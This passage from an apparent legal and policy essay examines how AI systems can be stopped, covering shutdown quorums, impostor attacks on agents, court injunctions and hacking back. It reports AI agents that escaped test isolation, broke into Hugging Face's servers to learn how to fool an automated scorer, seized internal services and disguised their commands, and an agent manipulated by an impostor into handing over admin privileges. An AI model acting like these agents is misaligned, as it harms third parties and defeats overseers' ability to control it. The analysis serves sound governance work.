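A pause might have prevented one false stop reported in *Agents of Chaos*. Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents email accounts, a chat server and access to files, then had researchers try to make them misbehave. When two of the agents began replying to each other, their owner panicked and took one of them down. A user had been prompting more replies every few messages, so the agents were not in an infinite loop. A suspension of a few minutes would have given the owner time to discover this.

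Quorums suit long shutdowns, where a mistake does more harm and the system is usually already paused while people decide. The group of holders has to be larger than the quorum. If each holder has an even chance of answering a call within ten minutes, three holders will all answer only about 13 per cent of the time, but at least three of ten will answer about 95 per cent of the time.

An employee who expects to lose her job over a false stop, and to gain nothing from a correct one, will wait until she is almost certain of the danger, even when the public would benefit from a stop at a 1 per cent chance. Immunity for stops ordered in good faith brings her threshold closer to the public's. It should not protect someone who invented the evidence or stopped a competitor's system to take its customers. Penalties are appropriate in those cases, as they are for railway passengers who pull the alarm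 maliciously, but imposing them requires a record of who ordered the stop.

### Impostors and hostile stops

Someone who does not hold the power to order a stop may also try to use it. In another of their tests, Shapira and colleagues had an impostor change his display name on the chat service Discord to match that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the change in the first channel he tried. In a new private channel, however, it judged ownership mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation, according to Perez. The impostor was therefore able to get it to shut itself down and hand over its administrative privileges.

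A stop command should come from an account the system can verify, and a separate mechanism should check whether that account has the authority to order this particular stop. The agent should have no part in either check. If the agent decides which commands are genuine, an impostor can persuade it to stop, and an agent that resists shutdown can treat a genuine command as fake.

An attacker can also get an agent to stop working without impersonating anyone. When a shutdown depends on the agent's own decision, it can be too easy to trigger and can also fail to last. In a third test, a researcher complained to an agent called Ash that it had published his name without his consent, which was true. He rejected every remedy it offered until it agreed to leave the server, and it began turning away users who had nothing to do with the dispute. Its owner reversed this with one message. Ash had announced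 more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it could not enforce this and replied whenever someone new wrote to it.

Attackers have targeted emergency shutdown equipment before. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found Triton, malicious software designed to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. Perez notes that it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An attacker who controls an AI company's stop system could use it to demand a ransom, or disable it just before a more harmful attack.

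The formula for false stops also applies to stolen accounts. If each of 100 holders has a 0.5 per cent chance of losing control of her account each year, there is about a 39 per cent chance that an attacker could take over at least one in that time. The chance of taking over at least three is about 1.4 per cent if the thefts are independent, though a thief who finds a way into one account may well use it on others. This is another reason to let a single account order only a short pause. A command to resume needs at least as much protection as a command to stop, because a dangerous agent, or whoever controls it, could forge one to end a justified stop.

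### Perez's proposal for several holders

Perez would require whoever controls each point where a system can be halted, from the model to the power supply, to keep a working way to stop the system and to use it when ordered, rather than rely on a single kill switch. An official could decide on a stop and a company could carry it out, but the law would have to connect the two. Before a system goes into use, all the companies needed to stop it would agree on a binding plan for doing so.

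He would also let the agency that supervises a system give emergency orders to infrastructure companies, such as cloud providers, services that host models and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools. The British clause on data centres, proposed in June, had a similar aim. Perez attaches more conditions:

- The order must be necessary to avert serious and imminent harm.
- It must identify the activity to be stopped, limit disruption to other users and give reasons.
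- It expires after a short period unless the agency shows afresh that it is still necessary.
- It states the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them.
- Those affected can obtain a prompt review.

This is in effect a public version of the pause that lapses unless confirmed. It would fix two of the main faults in the American bill, which sets neither an expiry date nor a test for resuming.

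Coordination is the hardest practical problem, and Perez acknowledges it. A single authority would have to stay in contact with every site, put the steps in the right order and check that each had worked. Dividing the job among several agencies would make this harder. If a complete halt needs six companies to act and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of responding in time, the chance that all six do so is only about 74 per cent. Perez describes how antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that spread from November 2008. Nobody could compel them, and a participant recalled that members would have quit if anyone had tried. A binding plan would help, although companies in different countries may still receive conflicting orders.

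An order protects other customers only if someone can identify the right servers, as with the British clause. Each additional switch also gives attackers another target. Perez proposes authenticating commands and keeping the controls out of the agent's reach, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

Perez also discusses processors that would stop running unless a manufacturer or regulator regularly renewed their authorisation. This would prevent some missed stops, because without renewal a system would halt even if nobody had noticed a danger. But an outage at the regulator, or an official who refused to renew for political reasons, could shut down harmless systems on a huge scale. Perez recognises that the scheme depends on who decides whether to renew and on what evidence. The scheme seems better suited to a few exceptionally dangerous models than to chips in general.

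Perez's proposals on evidence would do more for the pharmacist. In the European Union, a hospital must currently report a serious incident to the vendor first. Perez would have the hospital tell the regulator at the same time, and would give the hospital access to the vendor's test records. If the hospital provided credible evidence, the regulator would have to investigate and reach a reasoned decision within a fixed period. Outside evaluators would have a legal right to inspect models, challenge a developer's findings and get an answer from the regulator. More people could then trigger a decision, but they would not gain the power to make it. This would improve detection without adding many false stops.

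Perez assumes that some stops will fail anyway. He would require a manual control on AI-operated equipment such as the connected oven. This is compatible with strict authentication of remote commands, because a prankster would have to be in the room to use it. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain a minimum level of service during an interruption, and there would be copies of essential records that the agent could not alter.

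He would also delay when certain actions become irreversible, for example by holding a payment before it settles or keeping deleted files recoverable. The delay would apply only where the possible harm justifies it, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous. If the wholesaler held every cancelled insulin order for an hour before releasing the stock, the pharmacist could call two colleagues and compare the log with the shelves. Even if it took 40 minutes to agree on a stop, the stop would still save the insulin.

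## Citizens who ask a court to stop an AI system

If neither the developer nor the government will stop a dangerous AI system, a private person can ask a judge for an injunction, an order that requires or forbids particular conduct. In a US federal court, she must first show standing, the right to bring the case. To halt the system before trial, which could be years away, she must also meet a separate test for a preliminary injunction.

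### Injury, causation and redress

The US Constitution limits federal courts to deciding real disputes, and judges use standing to enforce that limit. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmentalists challenged a rule that they said would endanger animals overseas. Two of them had travelled to the habitats of the Nile crocodile and the Asian elephant and hoped to go back some day. The Supreme Court held that this hope was too vague, and that anyone who sues must show three things:

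- *Injury.* She has suffered a concrete harm that affects her personally, or will suffer one imminently.
- *Causation.* The harm results from the defendant's conduct, rather than the independent choice of someone outside the case.
- *Redress.* A ruling in her favour would probably prevent or repair the harm.

Congress had passed a law allowing any person to sue over such violations. The Court held that people still could not sue if their only complaint was that the government had disobeyed the law.

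*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) applied these rules to risk. A credit agency wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could claim damages for this. But the Court said that someone exposed to a future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". Anyone who wants to stop an AI system before it does damage would have to rely on that rule.

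A lawsuit is not ruled out just because a catastrophe would harm everyone. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the US Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The state was losing its own coastal land to rising seas, and regulation could slow the loss, though not end it. But the Court gave the state "special solicitude", which private claimants cannot expect. Reason's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Lighthiser v. Trump Kids' Climate Suit* reports that three appeals judges unanimously rejected a climate case brought by young people, partly because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

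It is harder to show that an unprecedented event is likely enough. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., let an environmental group challenge a rule that gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them could expect to develop the disease. A catastrophe with the same odds that struck everyone at once would pose the same risk to each member, but the group could no longer say that some of its members would probably be harmed, because most likely nobody would be.

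Judges have already considered a claim that a machine might destroy the world. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), two private individuals asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole. They argued that the United States should have studied the environmental effects before contributing $531 million. According to Tan, an editor at a Michigan law review, the government replied that the claimant's injury was not personal, because the event he feared could affect him only by destroying the entire world. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* (2009) explains that the judge dismissed the case partly because the US had paid less than 10 per cent of the cost.

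The Ninth Circuit rejected the appeal, *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), for lack of standing. The judges found only a speculative fear of harm, not a credible threat. According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), they also noted that the US government did not control the collider, so an order against the government would not have stopped it. They did not need the government's odd argument that a harm that would kill everyone is not a personal harm.

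Even a claim about a familiar hazard can fail this test. Hydrogen fluoride is a toxic chemical that has escaped from refineries before. In June 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed a case about its use, *Clean Air Council, et al. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency, et al.*, because the environmental groups had not alleged a "credible threat" that the harm would occur. He allowed them to file a fuller complaint. But according to the legal digest *Case Summaries*, restaurant owners who challenged Berkeley's restrictions on natural gas had standing without having to say exactly when the rules would hurt them. Standing was easier for them to show because the city had already passed the rules, whereas a refinery might never have a serious leak.

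### The test for a preliminary injunction

In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales. The Supreme Court held that a claimant seeking a preliminary injunction must show that:

1. She is likely to win the case.
2. She is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order.
3. The balance of hardships favours her.
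4. The order is in the public interest.

The Supreme Court called the lower courts' standard, a possibility of irreparable harm, "too lenient". It lifted the two restrictions that the Navy disputed, one of which required ships to shut off their sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards.

Some judges had weighed probabilities more flexibly. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant the injunction if:

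P × H₁ > (1 − P) × H₂

Here P is the chance that the claimant wins at trial, H₁ is the harm to her if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H₂ is the harm to the defendant if the judge wrongly grants it. An official should make essentially the same comparison before ordering a shutdown. It would justify withdrawing a system at a cost of $60 million to avert a 1 per cent chance of a $60 billion catastrophe.

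A judge who follows *Winter* would refuse an order to stop an AI system over a 1 per cent chance of disaster, because that chance does not make the harm "likely". This standard protects developers from claimants who imagine ever larger disasters, but it also excludes rare and extreme dangers, which are the main reason to want a shutdown power.

### A resident's claim against a model

Suppose a resident of Reno sues a Californian developer in federal court and asks the judge to shut down its most powerful model. Her expert estimates a 2 per cent chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe within ten years. No federal statute makes it unlawful to run a dangerous model, so she relies on state negligence law.

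| What she must show | Weakness in her claim | Evidence that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | The estimate is one expert's judgement about a distant event | Logs showing that the model has disrupted a service she depends on and still has access to it |
| Causation | The catastrophe might require a criminal to misuse the model | Proof that the model caused the disruption without such instructions |
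| Redress | Competitors sell similar models | Proof that this model has a fault the others lack |
| Likely irreparable harm | A 2 per cent chance is too low | Repeated incidents, or a test that reliably reproduces the fault |

The judge would probably dismiss her case for lack of injury without reaching the other three points. *Massachusetts v. EPA* would help her on redress, because reducing a risk can be enough.

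She also has trouble getting the evidence in the third column. The developer holds the logs and usually has to disclose them only if her case survives an initial motion to dismiss. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state but exempts those reports from its public records law.

Suppose a hospital's AI ordering agent has cancelled a diabetic patient's insulin twice this week. She has three days' supply left, and the vendor refuses to block further cancellations. Her injury is concrete and imminent, she can show its cause from a log, and a court order to block the cancellations would prevent it. A judge could issue a temporary restraining order the same day, if necessary before hearing from the vendor. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it.

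But that order would probably cover only the agent's power to cancel orders at her hospital. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about government policies, the Supreme Court held that injunctions should generally go no further than needed to give the claimants complete relief. To stop the model everywhere, the resident would have to show that no narrower order would protect her. She might be able to show this if the model kept regaining access to the hospital's systems through new accounts.

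### Citizen suits, public nuisance and attorneys general

American environmental statutes give private people more help. The Clean Water Act lets them sue a polluter that breaches its permit, or the head of the Environmental Protection Agency for failing to perform a mandatory duty. They must usually give 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the violation in court. The federal waste statute also allows suits over an "imminent and substantial endangerment", generally after 90 days' notice. For some violations involving toxic substances, claimants can sue as soon as they give notice.

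In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), one of these suits stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee to protect a small fish, though Congress exempted the dam the following year. Claimants still need standing, but it is easier to prove in pollution cases. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), people who had stopped swimming and fishing in a South Carolina river could sue a plant that was illegally discharging mercury into it, without having to prove that the mercury had damaged the river.

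An AI statute could copy this system, but it would first need to set rules that citizens could enforce against developers. No American law limits how often a model may hide its actions, the way a factory's permit limits how much mercury it may discharge. The notice periods would also have to be much shorter. If a customer had given 60 days' notice when Fable went offline in June, the notice period would have ended more than five weeks after the model returned.

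Public nuisance, which needs no new statute, covers unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or harbour. A private person can sue only if she has suffered a special injury, one that differs in kind from everyone else's. After an oil spill, fishermen who lose their catch can usually sue, but people who only lose the use of a beach cannot. This rule blocks the Reno resident's first claim again, because a catastrophe would threaten her in the same way as her neighbours. The rule is partly meant to spare defendants thousands of identical suits, but that reason is weak here because one order would protect everybody.

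State attorneys general do not need a special injury to bring a public nuisance case, and a state whose public hospitals had lost insulin orders would have its own injury in federal court. Federal agencies can also obtain broad orders. Perez describes a 2024 injunction, agreed between the Federal Trade Commission and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, that bars the company from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the models it had derived from customers' images. Attorneys general can act when the federal government does not, but most are elected and may prefer cases that attract publicity.

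### What state AI laws allow

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, gives residents no right to ask a court to halt a model. The main remedy is a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. The only injunction the act expressly offers a private person protects an employee who has faced retaliation for reporting a danger, and it would not stop the model.

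New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general and on civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives private people no right to sue. As Perez notes, neither statute authorizes anyone to interrupt a model, even after a developer reports that the model has deceived it.

More general state laws might allow a suit to stop an AI system. New York's attorney general can seek an injunction against repeated illegal acts in business. In California, a private person who has lost money or property through an unlawful business practice may ask a court to stop it. It is uncertain whether she could sue on this basis over a breach of SB 53. Even if she could, the court would most naturally order the developer to publish its safety plan or report an incident, because those are the duties it would have broken.

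SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have been much more useful. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and required them to be able to fully shut down their models. The attorney general could have sought an injunction to keep a dangerous model off the market or to make a developer build the means to shut a model down. A resident would still have had to persuade the attorney general to act.

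### The Dutch order against Grok

In Europe, associations can often sue without showing that they have suffered harm themselves. The EU's Representative Actions Directive lets approved consumer organisations seek injunctions against companies that breach listed EU laws, which now include the AI Act. The organisations don't have to prove that any consumer has lost money or that the company was negligent. Member states may require an organisation to ask the company to stop first, but it can sue if the company has not stopped within two weeks. Dutch law separately allows foundations to sue on behalf of the people whose interests they protect.

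Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that works against online sexual abuse, has won a court order against a generative AI service. On 29 December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched a feature that let users of its chatbot Grok edit images, and people used it to "undress" others without their consent. Offlimits concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026), and sent a formal demand on 4 February. A victim support fund backed the case (Golunova, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, 2026). On 26 March, a judge in Amsterdam ordered xAI and the platform X to stop generating and distributing such images of people living in the Netherlands.

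Offlimits had a clear legal basis, because Dutch law already prohibited making these images without consent. It could also gather evidence by using the product, whereas the Reno resident cannot demonstrate a catastrophe that way. Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images* reports that xAI said it had taken measures to prevent the abuse, but the court rejected this claim because Offlimits had used Grok to make a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing.

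The order restricts one kind of output and leaves the rest of Grok running. PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026) puts the penalty at €100,000 a day for each of three companies, capped at €10 million each, a limit reached after 100 days. A large company could afford that. The more serious threat is that xAI is barred from offering Grok on X at all while it is in breach of the order, according to Dairy News Australia's *Court rules against Grok over AI 'undressing' images*.

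### Facial recognition in São Paulo

Brazilian law lets public defenders and associations bring a "public civil action" to protect the rights of a whole group. Several of them sued the São Paulo Metro on 3 March 2022 over facial recognition in its new camera system, according to Biometric Update's *Brazilian subway operator pushing facial recognition despite sustained protests*. They relied mainly on data protection law and passengers' constitutional rights.

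Judge Cynthia Thomé ruled 19 days later. She called the dispute extremely complex and said that the technical questions needed further evidence (Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo, 2022). But the Metro had not explained precisely how it would store or use passengers' data, and the system could affect their fundamental rights, so she prohibited the Metro from operating facial recognition. She let it continue installing the equipment because it had invested heavily and stopping could cause irreversible losses. This was a sensible compromise, since cameras that aren't scanning faces do little harm to passers-by.

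A first attempt to lift the order failed in April, but the appeals court reversed it around October, which allowed the Metro to switch the system on. *Prefeitura suspende contratação do Sistema Smart Sampa* (Palhares and Villela, 2023) explains that the court saw no urgency or risk of serious harm and considered the claims about risk "premature and inconclusive".

Perez includes this case among his examples of courts halting harmful AI. According to Thomé's order, however, the system was not yet running. Global Voices' *Brazilian facial recognition ruling can set an important precedent for country-wide use* (2022) says it had been in use since early 2020. The court's description is probably more reliable. If so, the order delayed a launch by about six months rather than stopping a running system.

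Brazil also has the "popular action", which any citizen may bring against the government. A São Paulo councillor and others used one in May 2023 to challenge Smart Sampa, the city's plan for facial-recognition cameras. A court suspended the tender, but J1 Diário reports that a higher court overturned the suspension within days.

A slower case had a more lasting result. In 2018, the consumer group Idec sued ViaQuatro, the private operator of another São Paulo metro line, for using cameras to analyse passengers' faces for advertising. Idec won in 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023, when the court raised the fine fivefold to 500,000 reais (Idec (2023)).

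### Whether citizens should be able to sue over dangerous AI

The best argument for a citizen suit is that the government may have reasons not to act. The São Paulo Metro belongs to the state, so the state would have had to stop its own project. A government might also protect a developer that supplies its army, or lack the staff to investigate. H.R. 9917, the American kill switch bill, provides no way to challenge such inaction.

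The clearest objection to citizen suits is that they are slow. Thomé needed 19 days, and Offlimits waited 50 from its first demand. Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents before it knew whom to sue. A judge can sometimes act against an unidentified defendant, as the English High Court did in a case that Perez cites about intimate images from a lost phone. But a judge cannot order an unknown company to close an account. Citizen suits therefore work much better against harms that continue for weeks, like Grok's images, than against an agent that can do its damage in an hour.

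Judges also lack the expertise to assess a model and the means to check that a developer has obeyed. When the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models trained on users' faces, the order relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had deleted them. Perez points out that a regulator can build the ability to check through continuing supervision, but a court that issues a single order might not.

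Competitors could use citizen suits to take customers from a rival. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, asked a federal judge to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit business, partly by arguing that OpenAI was betraying its public mission. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025. Courts can reject weak claims, but a large company can afford to keep suing, and the defendant has to answer each claim.

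Allowing many claimants to sue in different courts would also recreate the unilateralist's curse. Suppose 20 people file similar claims against a harmless model, each before a different judge, and each judge independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly stopping it. The chance that at least one judge stops it is about 64 per cent. Sending every such claim to a single court would prevent this. A few of its judges could take turns on call and receive technical training in advance.

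That court could appoint its own experts, as federal judges may already do. It could choose them from a panel whose members disclose their ties to developers. At least some should come from outside the government, since a claimant may be suing because officials have ignored the danger. The judge could order a pause of a day or two based on a credible log and require the experts' opinion before extending it.

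Federal rules already require most claimants who obtain a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which compensates the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. The judge sets the amount, which is often token in public interest cases. Almost no resident could post a bond that covered a $60 million shutdown, but a large competitor could do so easily. The court should demand full security from competitors and make other claimants disclose who is paying for the case, so that a competitor cannot avoid the full bond by secretly funding a resident's case.

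The claimant should usually have to notify the regulator before suing, but for an urgent danger the notice period should be hours rather than 60 days. The regulator could order a stop, take over the case or explain in writing why it disagreed. Congress could also adopt Perez's proposed fixed deadline for decisions on credible evidence, and let citizens sue if the regulator missed it. The judge would then only have to order the regulator to decide, which needs much less expertise than judging whether a model is safe.

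Congress could write all of this into a statute, but it could not excuse the Reno resident from showing an injury. A state legislature could relax that requirement in its own courts, because Article III does not bind them. If the developer moved the case to federal court and she lacked standing there, the federal judge would have to send it back to state court.

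## Private defence against another party's AI system

When AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, the company had no time to get a court order and did not need one, because anyone may remove an intruder from their own computers. A victim has much less freedom to follow the intruder onto someone else's computers, even if the attack can only be stopped there.

### Who stopped what in July 2026

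OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of them had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

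Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with the most on Saturday. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up signals, but nobody connected them during the attack. The last action came on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, Hugging Face reported that it had closed the flaw, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and told law enforcement, but it still did not know whose model had attacked it.

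Hugging Face may not have stopped all the agents itself. METR found that many of their runs had already ended early on 12 July, but could not establish why. Other agents were still active inside Hugging Face the next day, so cutting them off did have an effect.

OpenAI had more control over the agents and noticed much less. Its own technical report gives the sequence:

- *27 June.* A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it.
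- *5 July.* After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service. They take it offline, make repairs and resume testing two days later.
- *17 July.* OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion has affected OpenAI's data.
- *19 July.* An alert reveals agents misbehaving inside OpenAI's own network.
- *20 July.* Investigators find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and ask Hugging Face to replace them. It has already replaced two, because its attacker had stolen them.
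- *23 to 29 July.* OpenAI shuts down the family of unreleased models that drove the attack.

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights an exchange on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion. OpenAI learned that it was the attacker when it tried to help Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had the authority and the capacity to stop the agents on its own network, so it could act without identifying them, but this protected only Hugging Face. OpenAI, the agents' developer, kept running the same models, and on 19 July agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI (2026) also acknowledged that the agents had used four accounts at four other services during the incident. Only OpenAI could have halted all of this, and its best chance was probably on 27 June. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered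 an earlier response.

### Acting on someone else's computer

Lawfare describes the usual legal distinction between monitoring one's own network and blocking malicious traffic, which companies may do, and "hacking back", which typically means acting on someone else's network. The wholesaler was well within its rights when it blocked the hospital agent's account on its own ordering site. Suppose its engineer had instead found the vendor's server password in a badly written order, logged in and shut down the agent. She would probably have broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and she might also have cut off 299 other hospitals.

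The Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it, or to knowingly send code and so intentionally damage a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue, usually if their losses reach $5,000 within a year. The Act exempts lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies but has no exception for self-defence. A prosecutor might decline to charge the engineer because her motive was good, but she would still have acted without authorisation.

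In a 2012 online debate about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which restricts access to computers without authorisation, Stewart Baker argued that a victim of data theft might have some authority to pursue the data onto the thief's machine. Orin Kerr replied that authorisation has to come from whoever controls the computer. Kerr's reading fits the statute better, because the statute protects computers, and a company that keeps a file on a rented server does not gain a right to enter every other server the file reaches. Eugene Volokh suggested that courts might read the traditional defence of property into the Act, but the question is unsettled and few companies would want to be the test case.

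Even in Hugging Face's response, the legality of one step is unclear. The agents had launched their attack from a computer that belonged to neither company, and Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from it during what it called a "counter-intervention". The summary that Schneier quotes does not explain how, or with whose permission. Unless the computer's owner or the hosting company agreed, copying the logs could have been unauthorised access, however useful they were to the investigation.

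The Act is hard to apply to the party that caused the trouble. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) considers that a person who knowingly did what the agents did would have committed a crime. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company is exposed to liability when an autonomous agent acts. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 and which spread far beyond his intentions. An appeals court upheld the student's conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access, even if he had not intended the damage. OpenAI's staff intended to run a test, and nothing in the published reports suggests that they intended anyone to enter Hugging Face's systems.

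The law may treat a defender who hacks back more harshly than a developer whose agents escape, because the defender acts on purpose. The better remedy for this apparent unfairness is to tighten the law on developers. Mishcon de Reya, a British law firm, sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 and asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause serious harm online.

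### Attempts to legalise hacking back

In 2017 members of Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have let victims of a cyberattack enter the attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt a continuing attack. Victims would have had to notify the FBI first and could not have destroyed other people's data. If they entered the wrong computer, its owner could still have sued. Neither the 2017 bill nor the 2019 version reached a floor vote, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

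Later bills proposed reviving letters of marque, the commissions with which governments once allowed private ships to attack foreign vessels. Representative David Schweikert introduced one in August 2025, and Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reports that Congress had taken no action on it. *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, from Senator Mike Lee's office, announced another on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion.

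On 12 August, President Trump acted without Congress and signed a memorandum on transnational cybercrime. It sets up a programme for companies to respond on behalf of hacking victims, according to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026). Gizmodo reports that participants must put up $1 million, which they can forfeit if they breach their contract. The programme's scope is uncertain. The security researcher Robert Graham wrote on his blog, quoted in The National (2026), that the memorandum appeared only to direct law enforcement agencies to list things they might let companies do. A president cannot amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by memorandum, so participants presumably depend on its exemption for law enforcement. Some lawyers think that exemption covers private contractors working under an agency's direction, but its wording mentions only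 the agencies.

Supporters of hacking back reasonably complain that the victim sees the attack first, while the police may not reply until it is over. According to Willison, the agents in July took less than 13 hours to get from a single foothold to control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers. Blocking them also left them free to try elsewhere. Letting bonded contractors retaliate under an agency's supervision would be safer than letting every victim do so, because the contractors would have money at stake and the agency could refuse permission.

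But Hugging Face could have done little with such a power. It would have been looking for a foreign criminal, but the source was a test at an American company, and neither Lee's bill nor the August memorandum seems designed for that situation. The computer that appeared to be attacking it was on the cloud platform Modal, running a research application that someone else had left open to the internet. OpenAI's investigators concluded that agents had exploited the application without compromising Modal. Disabling that computer would have harmed another victim, and the agents might have moved to another computer.

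Bloomberg Government cites critics who warn of this kind of collateral damage and of private operations that disrupt police investigations. In the July case, logs on that outside machine later helped Hugging Face reconstruct the attack. A counterattack that wiped the machine would have destroyed those logs.

AI makes mistaken attribution more likely, because agents can falsify their own records. METR found that agents had successfully disguised commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Hugging Face also had to separate real damage from decoy activity. If two companies both let AI systems retaliate automatically, a false clue could lead them to attack each other within minutes.

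Foreign governments may not accept a private company's authority to enter computers on their territory, a risk The National (2026) raised about Schweikert's bill. Schneier suggests that the July intrusion would have become an international crisis if the agents had come from a Chinese company. An American contractor hacking a Chinese laboratory in response would be unlikely to ease that crisis.

Lee's office also presents his bill as a deterrent. This is somewhat plausible for criminal gangs, which may choose an easier target. But the threat of a counterattack would not deter an agent trying to pass a test unless its developer had trained it to respond to such threats, so retaliation would work only by physically or technically disabling the agent. The evidence from July supports faster warnings between companies much more strongly than a right to hack back.

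### What older law allows

Courts have dealt with urgent self-help for centuries, mostly in disputes about land, animals and ships. Several doctrines let a private person interfere with someone else's property without asking a judge.

| Doctrine | What it allows | Example | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence of property | Reasonable force to keep out or remove an intruder | Iowa farm owners rigged a shotgun inside an empty house and had to compensate the trespasser it wounded (*Katko v. Briney*, 1971) | The intruder, unless the force was excessive |
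| Private necessity | Using another's property to escape a greater harm | A ship stayed tied to a Minnesota dock during a storm and battered it (*Vincent v. Lake Erie*, 1910) | The person who acted |
| Public necessity | Destroying property to avert a public disaster | The chief magistrate of San Francisco had a house blown up to stop a fire (*Surocco v. Geary*, 1853) | The owner of the property |
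| Abatement of a nuisance | Removing something that interferes with one's own land | An English landowner cut branches that hung over his boundary (*Lemmon v Webb*, 1894) | Whoever caused the nuisance, unless the removal did needless damage |

The overhanging branches are the closest analogy for an AI agent. The House of Lords held that the landowner did not have to give notice before cutting them, because he could do so without leaving his own land. He would generally have had to warn his neighbour before going next door to fell the tree, except in an emergency. Blocking an agent's account is similar to cutting the branches, while disabling the server that runs it is closer to felling the tree.

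All these doctrines require the person to act reasonably, and they share most of their other limits. The danger must usually be too urgent to leave to the owner, the police or a court. In *Burton v Winters* (1993), an English court refused to let a woman remove part of a garage that stood a few inches over her boundary, because another judge had already declined to order its removal. The response must also be proportionate to the threatened harm and do no more damage than necessary. Suspending one agent may meet that test even if erasing its server would not.

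*Katko* suggests a further limit on automated defences. The shotgun in that case fired at whoever opened the bedroom door, without anyone judging whether the visitor was dangerous. Software that automatically attacks the apparent source of an intrusion has the same fault, and the source may be a hospital computer that someone else has taken over. Automatic blocking on one's own network is much easier to justify, because an error usually causes only a lost connection.

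The rules on who pays afterwards vary more than the other limits. The shipowner in *Vincent* had acted sensibly, but he still had to pay for the damage to the dock because he had saved his ship at the dock owner's expense. That rule is attractive for AI emergencies. If the wholesaler's engineer could lawfully log in to the vendor's server to save patients, the wholesaler should pay for whatever she broke and could then try to recover the money from the vendor. But under public necessity, the innocent owner usually gets no compensation, which gives people a reason to exaggerate the disaster they are averting.

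Courts have not settled whether any of these defences would defeat a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and criminal courts apply a stricter version of necessity. These defences would in any case have helped Hugging Face very little, because it learned whose system to disable only after the danger had passed.

### Court orders against botnets

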